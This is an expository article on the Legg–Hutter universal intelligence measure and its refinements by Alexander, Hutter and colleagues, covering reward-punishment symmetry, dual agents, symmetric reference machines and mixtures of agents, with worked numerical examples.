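# Alexander and Hutter's refinements of the Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure

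## What does the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence calculate?

The Legg–Hutter measure is a mathematical definition of intelligence for any agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. It is the reward the agent would collect on average across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set it out in full in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and two later papers build on their formula. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows environments to punish agents as well as reward them. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Quarel and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens to the score when several agents are combined into one.

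### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter began by collecting psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, from Alfred Binet's in 1905 to Robert Sternberg's in 2003, and looking for what they had in common. Most of the definitions describe an individual who succeeds at something in partly unfamiliar surroundings. Legg and Hutter summarized this as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then gave each part of that sentence a mathematical counterpart.

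The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a number called the reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The record of these exchanges is the history, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. Agents are defined only by their behavior, so an algorithm and a huge look-up table that always behave alike are the same agent. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well a system works.

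The Legg–Hutter measure has no separate symbol for goals. Legg and Hutter assume that the agent always aims to collect reward, and the environment determines what is rewarded. This is like using treats to teach a dog a task that can't be explained to it. If an environment rewards winning at chess, the agent's goal there is to win at chess.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a game played with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and gets paid if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the payment is the reward. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and switch.

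An agent's result in such a game depends partly on chance, so the formula uses the expected total reward, which is the average over everything that chance might do. It is written $V_\mu^\pi$ for agent π in environment μ. But the game never ends, so at a dollar a round, any player who continues to be right some of the time earns an infinite total. Which agent does better can also depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 per round for 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead.

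The usual remedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, is to shrink rewards by a fixed factor for each round of delay. Legg and Hutter rejected this because a factor of 0.95 makes an agent look only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any horizon one picks, some task needs a longer one. They instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment's reward schedule determines how far ahead an agent needs to look. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess is worth 1/2 in round one, 1/4 in round two, 1/8 in round three and so on. The expected total reward is then 1/2 for a player who always guesses one head, 1/4 for one who always guesses two heads, and 1/3 for one who guesses at random.

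### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, subject to the limit on total reward. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can output the probability that a fair coin lands heads, which is one half, even though no program can predict the flips themselves.

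There are infinitely many such environments. If they all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, so some must count for more than others. To decide which, Legg and Hutter appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An IQ test counts 58 as wrong, so it rewards a preference for simplicity. For the measure to reward that preference too, at least on average, simple environments must carry more weight.

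Legg and Hutter measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a trillion coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. That length depends on the programming language, so one has to choose a reference machine, which in effect fixes the language. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

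The weight of an environment is then $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit of program halves it.

The sum of the weights is finite because the reference machine must be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. For example, if 10, 110 and 11100 are valid programs, then 1 cannot be. Suppose we toss a coin to choose each digit of a program, stopping as soon as we have a valid one. The chances of getting 10, 110 and 11100 are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Since no valid program is the beginning of another, we can get at most one of them, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1. Without the condition, every string of every length could be a program, and the strings of each length would add another 1 to the total.

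Putting the pieces together gives the formula for the Legg–Hutter intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon):

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

For every environment, take the agent's expected total reward, multiply it by the environment's weight, and add up the results.

K measures the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, not how hard it is to do well there. An environment might take a very long program to describe and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter nonetheless weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor ranks hypotheses about the world by simplicity, regardless of how hard the world is to do well in.

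### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Real environments would need longer programs, and the rewards below are invented. The first environment rewards pressing the left of two buttons, the second rewards alternating between the buttons, and the third is a small board game. Agent A learns the button tasks quickly but plays the game very badly. Agent B plays the game perfectly but does poorly on the button tasks.

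| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected total reward | Adds to A's score | B's expected total reward | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2000 | 0.2 | 0.0500 |
| Alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.0500 | 0.4 | 0.0500 |
| Board game | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 1.0 | 0.0313 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.2531** | | **0.1313** |

B has the higher plain average, 0.53 against 0.43, but A scores nearly twice as high as B under the Legg–Hutter weights. B's lead of 0.9 in the board game adds less than 0.03 to its weighted score, while A's smaller lead of 0.6 in the simplest environment adds 0.15.

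These environments differ by only three bits. If they differed by ten, one would weigh about a thousand times as much as the other. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, counted this as a fault of the measure: almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The exact cut-off varies with the reference machine, but one always exists. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, and since the weights have a finite sum, everything beyond a certain point adds next to nothing. Whether this is a fault depends on how far one trusts Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter wanted simple environments to matter more. The weight halves with every added bit because programs are written in binary, and that rate is harder to derive from anything psychologists have said about intelligence.

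The weighting ranks agents sensibly in the cases that Legg and Hutter discuss. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, collects a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine is useless in the rest. They place it below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. An agent whose table covers the last two steps ranks higher, because it can discover that alternating brings reward. An agent that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. They illustrate the advantage of planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every round, while climbing gives nothing in the current round and sixteen times the resting reward in the next, on the way down, so only the agent that looks ahead has a reason to climb.

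These rankings rest on informal arguments, not proofs. A table covering two steps takes longer to fill than a table covering one, and slower learning reduces reward, so the two-step agent will not beat the one-step agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter concede that as agents get more complicated, it usually becomes hard to establish which of two has the higher score.

### The highest score, and why nobody can compute it

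The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Hutter designed it some years before the measure, which grew out of that work. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and starts by giving each the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight away from environments that predicted the history badly. It then considers every possible future, averages over the hypotheses using their current weights, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

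Υ can be read as the reward an agent should expect in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely to be drawn. AIXI scores highest because it plans for exactly this distribution. It need not be the best agent in any particular environment. An agent built for chess can beat it at chess, at least at first, because AIXI has to learn that it is playing chess.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, mainly because of K. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) identifies this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason that K is uncomputable. One can lower the estimate of K by finding shorter programs, but no general method can confirm that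 the shortest has been found.

Computable agents can still score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. They pointed out that an agent can do well by memorising what AIXI would do for a long enough opening stretch, because rewards after that barely affect the score. Such an agent needs only a finite table, but filling in the table correctly would require AIXI's own calculation.

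Legg and Hutter always presented the formula as a definition, not a test. They compared it with the definition of a random sequence, which mathematicians accept even though no finite set of checks can prove a sequence random. For a practical test, they suggested trying the agent in randomly generated environment programs, or replacing K with a quantity that is computable because it also counts running time. The comparison with randomness seems a fair defence of the concept, but it leaves claims about exact scores resting on proof rather than measurement, which is a good reason to want theorems.

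The definition is still used as a theoretical reference point. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, place human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends with AIXI. They say they do not mean the score literally, and they warn that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for merely linear gains in intelligence.

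### Rewards between 0 and 1

In the 2007 definition, every reward is a number between 0 and 1, so an environment can add to an agent's total reward but never reduce it. The expected total is therefore zero or more in every environment. Since every weight is also positive, no agent can score below zero.

No agent can score zero. One of the computable environments gives every agent, even one designed to fail, a reward of 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Every agent's score is therefore at least that environment's weight.

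Luck pushes scores up further. The player who always guesses one head ignores its rewards, and would keep guessing one head even if the coins were biased and it never won again. With fair coins it still has an expected total reward of 1/2, which counts towards its score just as it would for an agent that had worked out the odds. Legg and Hutter expected an agent that acts at random to score low, and it probably does, but no fixed score marks the absence of intelligence. How much an agent gains from luck depends on which easy environments have short programs, and that depends on the reference machine, as all the weights do.

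In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander predicted that nobody would prove any substantial structural property of the Legg–Hutter measure, because such a property would either depend on particular choices in the definition or be too general to be strong. Two years later, he and Hutter presented a structural result at AGI 2021, a conference on artificial general intelligence. They showed that if rewards range from −1 to 1 and the reference machine meets a symmetry condition, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly zero. At AISTATS 2023, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, Alexander, David Quarel, Len Du and Hutter presented theorems about a family of measures that add up expected total rewards with fixed non-negative weights. The Legg–Hutter measure is the prototype of that family.

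## Can an agent have negative intelligence?

An agent cannot have negative intelligence under Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, because no environment gives a negative reward. Legg and Hutter had wanted the set of environments to be as large as possible, so Alexander and Hutter expanded it to include environments that give negative rewards, or punishments. They argue that if intelligence is the ability to extract reward on average across many environments, an agent that extracts punishment instead should have a negative score.

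Rewards now come from a finite set of fractions between −1 and 1, and the set must contain −r whenever it contains r. The limit on total reward also has to change. Without punishments, an agent's running total can only rise, so it either approaches some value or grows without limit. With punishments, it can also oscillate forever. For example, if an environment alternates between rewards of −1 and 1 whatever the agent does, the running total alternates between −1 and 0. Alexander and Hutter therefore count only well-behaved environments, which are the computable environments where every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. The formula for Υ is otherwise the same.

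### Swapping rewards and punishments

The central idea of the 2021 paper is the dual, which is what one gets by swapping the sign of every reward. The dual of a history s, written $\bar{s}$, is the same record with each reward r replaced by −r. Agents and environments have duals too:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \bar{s}) \qquad\qquad \bar{\mu}(o, r \mid s) = \mu(o, -r \mid \bar{s})$$

The dual of an agent π acts as π would if the sign of every reward were flipped. The dual of an environment μ gives a reward of −r wherever μ would have given r. Because μ's output may depend on earlier rewards, its dual also flips the signs of the rewards in the history before applying μ.

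Suppose the environment μ rewards only the agent's first two moves, giving 1/2 for each L and −1/2 for each R. Agent π opens with L, repeats its last action after a positive reward, and otherwise switches. In μ, it plays L twice and gets a total reward of 1. In the dual of μ, where the rewards have opposite signs, it gets −1/2 for L, switches to R and gets 1/2, for a total of 0.

The dual of π also plays L first, because it has not yet received a reward to negate. After that, it repeats its last action if the reward was negative and switches otherwise. In μ, it gains 1/2, switches to R and loses that 1/2. In the dual of μ, it loses 1/2, repeats L and loses another 1/2. The last row of the table is an agent that always plays L.

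| Agent | Total in μ | Total in the dual of μ |
|---|---|---|
| π | 1 | 0 |
| Dual of π | 0 | −1 |
| Always L | 1 | −1 |

The dual of π does not lose in μ what π gains there. Its result is the reverse of π's only if the environment is swapped too: π earns 1 in μ, and its dual earns −1 in the dual of μ. In their Theorem 5, Alexander and Hutter prove that this always happens:

$$V_{\bar{\mu}}^{\bar{\pi}} = -V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

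The proof compares histories one step at a time. The dual of π is as likely to take an action after $\bar{s}$ as π is after s, and the dual of μ is as likely to send the reward −r after $\bar{s}$ as μ is to send r after s. So π and μ produce any given history with the same probability as their duals produce its dual. The two histories have opposite total rewards, so the average total reward for the duals is the negative of the average for π and μ. It follows that the dual of a well-behaved environment is well-behaved.

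### Why not subtract 1?

Another way to turn rewards between 0 and 1 into punishments is to subtract 1 from each. Alexander and Hutter chose to swap signs partly because subtraction can make a well-behaved environment stop being well-behaved. Suppose an environment gives every agent 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. Swapping signs changes the first reward to −1 and leaves the rest at 0, for a total of −1. Subtracting 1 changes the first reward to 0 and every later one to −1, so the total falls without limit.

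Subtracting 1 from every reward also leaves the agent's goal unchanged. The total reward falls by the same amount for all plans of the same length, so the best plan stays the same. An agent that knows its environment perfectly would behave as before, but it would generally behave differently if the signs of the rewards were swapped.

This changes if the agent can leave. Alexander and Hutter give the example of a slot machine. A player should never quit if it always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should quit at once if it always pays between −1 and 0 dollars. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this for an agent that knows its environment and can take an action that permanently ends the interaction. They treat this end as death and give it a value of 0 because no more rewards arrive. The agent avoids certain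 death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. Subtracting 1 from the rewards can therefore change whether an agent prefers to stop, but it does not produce an agent with the opposite goal.

### When the scale is symmetric about zero

Whether an agent and its dual also get opposite scores depends on the weights of the environments. Suppose μ has a complexity of 3 bits and its dual 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In these two environments alone, π scores 1/8 and its dual scores −1/32. The agent that always plays L learns nothing, but it scores 1/8 − 1/32 = 3/32 because the environment that favors L has the shorter program.

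If both complexities are 3, π scores 1/8, its dual scores −1/8, and the agent that always plays L scores 0. Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if every computable environment has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its dual. On any such machine, their Theorem 14 gives

$$\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

To see why, take any environment μ. In μ, the dual of π earns the negative of what π earns in the dual of μ, and μ and its dual have equal weights. So each term in the score of the dual of π cancels a term in the score of π. No term is left over, because every well-behaved environment is the dual of exactly one environment, which may be itself.

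An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, because swapping their signs doesn't change its behavior. Its score must then equal its own negative, so it is zero (Corollary 16 of the paper). This covers agents that repeat one action, agents that act at random, and agents that respond to observations in elaborate ways but never to rewards. They lose in the dual of each environment whatever they gain by luck in the original. An agent can also respond to rewards and still score zero. For example, an agent that repeats any action followed by a nonzero reward, good or bad, is its own dual too.

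Alexander and Hutter had an informal reason to expect this symmetry of any measure that averages performance. They argue that it would be strange if π earned positive rewards on average and its dual, which applies the same ingenuity to seeking punishments, earned the same. An agent could toss a coin at the start, then behave throughout as π after heads and as the dual of π after tails. The dual of this agent does the same with heads and tails exchanged, which hardly seems a real difference, so both should have the same score. That score has to be zero to avoid the strange result. But the coin-tossing agent should also score the average of π and its dual, so those two scores must be opposites. Alexander and Hutter call the symmetry natural and reasonable, but not an absolute law. Alexander and colleagues later made the step from zero scores to opposite scores rigorous.

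The same method works for other symmetries. In an exercise for the reader, Alexander and Hutter consider relabeling the actions, for example by exchanging L and R everywhere. If relabeling never changes an environment's complexity, it never changes an agent's score either.

### Earlier uses of zero as a baseline

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already proposed, in *Measuring universal intelligence*, that random behavior should score zero. They wanted a test that an examiner could stop at any time. If rewards are never negative, even a random agent's total rises as the test goes on, so a rising total doesn't show that the agent is learning. They therefore proposed rewards between −1 and 1 and "balanced" environments, in which a random agent's expected reward is zero.

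One of their examples is a robot with three buttons. In each round a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells. The robot gets 1 for pressing the button under the white ball, −1 for the button under the black ball and 0 for the other. (For an ape, they suggest, these could be two bananas, none and one.) The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2 per round, and robots that stick to the second or third button average −1/4. A random robot averages 0, so the environment is balanced, but a robot that pays no attention can still do well in it. A symmetric machine deals with this by giving equal weight to the dual game, where the black ball pays and the white ball costs. (To be well-behaved, both games would need payments that shrink over time.)

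*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) came closer to the later construction. It describes a practical test whose environments are random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are negated. Since the bit is random, an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero, and it did score zero in their tests on 10,000 sampled programs. Legg and Veness credit this baseline to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. They also ran each program twice, once with each value of the bit, to make the estimates less noisy. This helped much more for the random agent, whose gains and losses largely cancelled, than for other agents, where the improvement was typically less than a factor of 1.5.

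### Building a symmetric machine

Alexander and Hutter adapted the extra bit to Kolmogorov complexity. They prove that symmetric reference machines exist (Theorem 11) by turning any reference machine into one.

A reference machine handles only bit strings, so each history s needs a code, written ⌈s⌉. A program y specifies an environment if, for every history s, the machine outputs the probabilities of the next observation and reward when it runs y followed by ⌈s⌉. Every program for the new machine begins with a one-bit keyword, POS or NEG. After POS, the new machine runs the old one on the rest of the input. After NEG, it finds the history at the end of the input, flips the signs of its rewards, runs the old machine on the result, and flips the signs of the rewards in the output.

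The machine has to locate the start of the history's code, so the codes must be suffix-free, meaning that no code is the ending of another. One way to ensure this is to put every code in brackets and use brackets nowhere else.

If POS followed by y specifies μ, then NEG followed by y specifies the dual of μ, and the two programs are equally long. Each environment's new complexity is 1 plus its own old complexity or its dual's, whichever is smaller. In the example, the old complexities of 3 and 5 both become 4. Each environment then has a weight of 1/16, so π scores 1/16, its dual scores −1/16, and the agent that always plays L scores 0.

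Alexander and Hutter see this as removing a bias. Reinforcement learning treats positive numbers as good, but the opposite convention would work equally well. They suggest that an unbiased language should require each program to specify which convention it uses.

There is a gap in the proof, however. The check that follows comes from no published source. The new machine is not prefix-free, as a reference machine must be: it sometimes accepts both an input and a longer input that begins with it. Take a history s that contains a nonzero reward, so that s and $\bar{s}$ have different codes, and write ⌈⟨⟩⌉ for the code of the empty history. The old machine may accept both of these inputs, since neither is the beginning of the other:

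- y⌈$\bar{s}$⌉
- y⌈s⌉⌈⟨⟩⌉

Because the old machine is universal, it accepts both inputs above for some choice of y. Given NEG y⌈s⌉, the new machine swaps the signs in s and runs the old machine on the first input, which the old machine accepts. Given NEG y⌈s⌉⌈⟨⟩⌉, the new machine finds an empty history at the end, with no signs to swap, so it runs the old machine on the second input, which the old machine also accepts. The new machine therefore accepts both NEG y⌈s⌉ and a longer input that begins with it.

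The problem is minor because the sum of the weights is still finite. An environment and its dual each get half of the larger old weight, so their combined weight does not increase. For example, weights of 1/8 and 1/32 both become 1/16. The two weights are also equal, provided the empty program, which has no keyword, is excluded. Theorem 14 requires only a finite sum and equal weights for duals, so it still holds for this machine.

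The construction can also be repaired by having the new machine run the old one on the unchanged input after NEG before swapping any signs, and continue only if the old machine accepts. The new machine then accepts an input after NEG only if the old machine does, so it is prefix-free because the old one is. No environment is lost, since a program that specifies an environment must work for every history, with or without swapped signs.

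### Is a very negative score a sign of skill?

Someone who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false test probably knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter use this example to argue that the absolute value of Υ, which ignores the minus sign, might be the better measure of intelligence. If an agent's score is negative, we could charitably assume that it wants punishment. They add that this would fit better with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They also quote Plato's Socrates, who points out that lying every time takes knowledge, because an ignorant person trying to lie may tell the truth by accident.

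The symmetry theorem strengthens this argument. On a symmetric machine, an agent cannot get a negative score by bad luck alone, because an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero. An agent with a negative score must therefore respond differently to rewards and punishments. But an agent that reliably collects punishment, however cleverly, fails at the only goal in Legg and Hutter's definition.

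Alexander and Hutter consider Υ and its absolute value equally valid measures. Υ measures performance, while its absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push rewards to an extreme in either direction. This seems mathematically right to me, but the word "intelligence" doesn't comfortably describe both.

### Can one compute the sign?

An agent with a negative score could be as useful as its dual, since its user would only have to swap the signs of its rewards before it received them. But the user would first have to know that the score was negative. Alexander and Hutter ask whether a program could work out the sign of Υ from a description of the agent.

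On some asymmetric machines, no agent can have negative intelligence. If the simplest environment gives every agent a total reward of 1 and outweighs all the others combined, every score is positive. On a symmetric machine, the dual of that environment has the same weight and gives every agent −1, so the two cancel.

They then describe a symmetric machine on which no program can compute the sign. Two environments, μ and its dual, dominate the score. In μ the agent first receives 0.01. If it then types in the code of a program T, it receives −0.51, followed by zeros while the environment runs T. If T ever stops, the agent receives 1. Its total is therefore 0.50 if T stops and −0.50 if T runs forever. If it never types in a program, it keeps the 0.01.

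The first reward tells the agent which of the two environments it is in. Consider an agent that types in T if the first reward is positive and types nothing if it is negative:

| | T stops | T runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| Total in μ | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total in the dual of μ | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| **Sum** | **0.49** | **−0.51** |

The two environments have equal weights, and the weights of the others are too small to change the sign of the sum. So the agent's score is positive if T halts and negative if it doesn't. A program that could compute the sign for every such agent would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Allowing the program to give a wrong answer, or none, for agents that score zero doesn't help, because none of these agents scores zero.

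This result applies to one specially built machine. Alexander and Hutter left open whether there is any symmetric machine on which a program can compute the sign of an agent's score, even if the program only has to be right about nonzero scores.

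## What happens to measured intelligence when agents are combined?

Alexander and Hutter's informal case for a symmetric scale relied on an agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two other agents to imitate throughout. Alexander and colleagues showed how to define such an agent and proved that its score is the average of the other two agents' scores. They took the idea from sortition, the practice of choosing officeholders by lot.

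Their theorems cover more than the Legg–Hutter measure. A weighted intelligence measure gives each well-behaved environment μ a fixed weight $w_\mu \geq 0$ and scores an agent by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

The Legg–Hutter measure uses the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. A measure that gave one chess environment a weight of 1 and all others 0 would also qualify, so the results below don't depend on Occam's razor or Kolmogorov complexity.

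### An agent with nowhere to store the draw

It is easy to program an agent that picks one of several agents at random and acts as that agent from then on. The program draws a random number when it starts and stores the result. But in Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is only a function of the history and has no memory in which to store the draw. Some programs have no counterpart in the framework at all. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks the computer's clock and behaves as one agent in the morning and another in the afternoon, which is impossible in the framework because it has no clock.

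But the history includes the agent's past actions, and the agent can use these in place of memory. Suppose agent A always plays L, agent B always plays R, and the lot picks A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. The combined agent should play L first with probability 1/4. If the history shows that it played L, the lot must have picked A, so it should keep playing L.

Drawing again at every move would give a different agent. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for playing L and then R in the first two rounds, and 0 otherwise. A and B never play that sequence, so they both get 0, as does an agent that sticks to one draw. An agent that redraws gets 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 on average. If the reward for the sequence were −1 instead, the redrawing agent would average −3/16, while A and B would still get 0.

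### The mixture formula

Let $P^\pi(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that agent π gives to the actions in history h, taking the observations and rewards as given. For agents $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ with positive weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ that add up to 1, the mixture agent σ plays action a after history h with probability

$$\sigma(a \mid h) = \frac{w_1 P^{\pi_1}(ha) + \cdots + w_n P^{\pi_n}(ha)}{w_1 P^{\pi_1}(h) + \cdots + w_n P^{\pi_n}(h)}$$

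where ha is the history h followed by a. In the example, the probability of a second L after a first is (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0) / (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0) = 1. The denominator is zero only if h contains an action that the mixture would never have taken at that point. A function needs some value even there, so the definition gives every action the same probability.

Alexander and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating by an observer who knows that one of the agents is choosing the actions, but not which one. The observer starts with the weights as the probabilities that each agent is the one acting, updates them after each action, and uses them to predict the next action. The mixture plays each action with the probability that this observer gives it.

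With A and B, a single action shifts all the weight to one member. The weights change more slowly if the members themselves act at random. Suppose one member plays L 80% of the time, the other plays L 20% of the time, and they start with equal weights. The mixture first plays L with probability 0.5. If it does, the first member's weight rises to 0.8, and the probability of another L is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two Ls, the first member's weight is about 0.94 and the probability of a third L is about 0.76.

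Rewards affect these weights only through the actions that follow them. If the lot picks A and the environment punishes every L, the mixture keeps playing L and never learns which of its members is doing best. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, makes more use of the same kind of updating. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI keeps a weighted collection of possible agents, updates the weights according to how well each agent predicts Self-AIXI's own actions, and uses the weighted agents to forecast what it will do later. It then picks the action with the best expected result, whereas a mixture agent acts with the probabilities it has calculated.

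### Why the scores average

To find the probability that the mixture takes all the actions in a history, multiply the formula's values along the way. Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

$$P^\sigma(h) = w_1 P^{\pi_1}(h) + \cdots + w_n P^{\pi_n}(h)$$

In the 80% and 20% example, the probability of two Ls is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, which is the average of 0.64 and 0.04.

The probability that a history occurs in an environment is $P^\sigma(h)$ times the probability that the environment sends the observations and rewards in h. The second factor is the same whichever agent is playing. Every history therefore occurs with the weighted average of its probabilities under the members, and so the expected reward over any number of rounds is a weighted average too. Letting the number of rounds grow gives the same result for the expected total reward. Multiplying by the environments'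 weights and adding up then gives Theorem 14 of the 2023 paper:

$$\Upsilon(\sigma) = w_1 \Upsilon(\pi_1) + \cdots + w_n \Upsilon(\pi_n)$$

The button-presser and the board-game player from the earlier example scored 0.2531 and 0.1313. An equal mixture of them scores 0.1922. An agent that recognized the environment from its first observation and then acted as whichever of the two does better there would score 0.2813.

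Alexander and colleagues say that mixing avoids unexpected emergent behavior. The theorem rules out two agents' weaknesses or strengths compounding in a mixture, because only one member is in charge throughout an interaction. It doesn't apply to teams whose members talk, divide up the work or check each other's answers. The result can fail even when members only take turns. The redrawing agent, for example, earns 3/16 where both of its members earn 0.

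The theorem is also about averages. For example, an equal mixture of an agent that always earns 1 and one that always earns −1 has an expected total reward of 0, though in any single run it earns either 1 or −1.

### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists have known the core of this result since 1953. A player in a game with several moves can randomize by drawing a complete plan at the start, called a mixed strategy, or by randomizing separately at each decision, called a behavior strategy. Harold Kuhn proved that if a game has perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they knew and did at their earlier moves, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavior strategy that leads to each outcome with the same probability. Agents in the Legg–Hutter framework have perfect recall because they respond to the whole history.

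Choosing an agent at random is like using a mixed strategy, and the mixture formula converts it into a behavior strategy. In *Lecture 13*, a set of game theory course notes, Sakos (2025) proves Kuhn's theorem using the same ratio, and also assigns equal probabilities where the denominator is zero. Kuhn proved the theorem for finite games, and Robert Aumann extended it to infinite ones in 1964. Alexander and colleagues do not cite Kuhn. Their paper is original less for the formula than for what they prove with it about intelligence measures.

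Kuhn also proved the converse, that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy, the game must have perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks leave this out. An agent that saw only the latest observation could not imitate the mixture of A and B, because it wouldn't know whether it had played L before and could only draw at random again.

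The absent-minded driver is a puzzle about the same difference. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997, and Aumann, Hart and Perry re-examined it in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. In a simple version, a driver wants to take the second of two exits but can't tell them apart. A driver who decides at the start to take every exit, or none, always fails. A driver who continues with probability 1/4 at each exit succeeds 3/16 of the time, the same rate as with redrawing.

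### A proof of the coin-toss argument

Two steps in Alexander and Hutter's coin-toss argument rested on intuition. Theorem 14 now proves the first, that an agent that tosses a coin between π and its dual scores the average of the two. The second was that exchanging heads and tails makes no real difference. The mixture formula can be used to prove this by showing that the equal mixture of π and its dual is its own dual. Reversing the signs of the rewards in a history swaps the terms for π and its dual, and since their weights are equal, the sums stay the same.

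Alexander and colleagues call an agent self-dual if it is its own dual. A measure is weakly symmetric if every self-dual agent scores zero, and strongly symmetric if every agent and its dual have opposite scores. Theorem 26 shows that any weighted intelligence measure with one property has the other. Under weak symmetry, the equal mixture of π and its dual scores zero, so by Theorem 14

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Upsilon(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = 0$$

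and the two scores are opposite. The converse follows in the same way as the 2021 result for agents that ignore their rewards.

The 2021 argument started by assuming that an agent and its dual never have the same nonzero score. This assumption looks weaker than the other two properties but is equivalent to them. It implies that self-dual agents score zero, because each has the same score as its dual, and it follows from the property that an agent and its dual always have opposite scores.

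Alexander and colleagues motivate weak symmetry by saying agents that ignore their rewards should score zero. But weak symmetry requires more than that, since some self-dual agents respond to rewards. The following unpublished example shows that the difference matters. An environment starts with a reward of 0 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and −1/2 a quarter of the time. If the first reward was 0, it then gives a reward of 1/2 for L and −1/2 for R. Otherwise it gives −1/2 for L and 1/2 for R. All later rewards are 0.

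An agent that ignores its rewards can only guess which action will be rewarded, so its expected total is 0. An agent that plays L after a first reward of 0 and R after any other has an expected total of 1/2. This agent is self-dual because it reacts in the same way to 1/2 and −1/2. A measure that puts all its weight on this environment therefore gives zero to every agent that ignores its rewards, but it isn't symmetric because it gives this self-dual agent 1/2. Someone could reasonably accept zero for agents that ignore their rewards and still want to give this agent credit for using rewards as information.

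### Which agents can an environment single out?

Alexander and colleagues call a set of agents separable if there is an environment where every member has a higher expected total reward than every non-member, or where every member has a lower one. They call a set discernable if there is an environment where no member has the same expected total reward as any non-member. In that environment, a member may earn more than some non-members and less than others.

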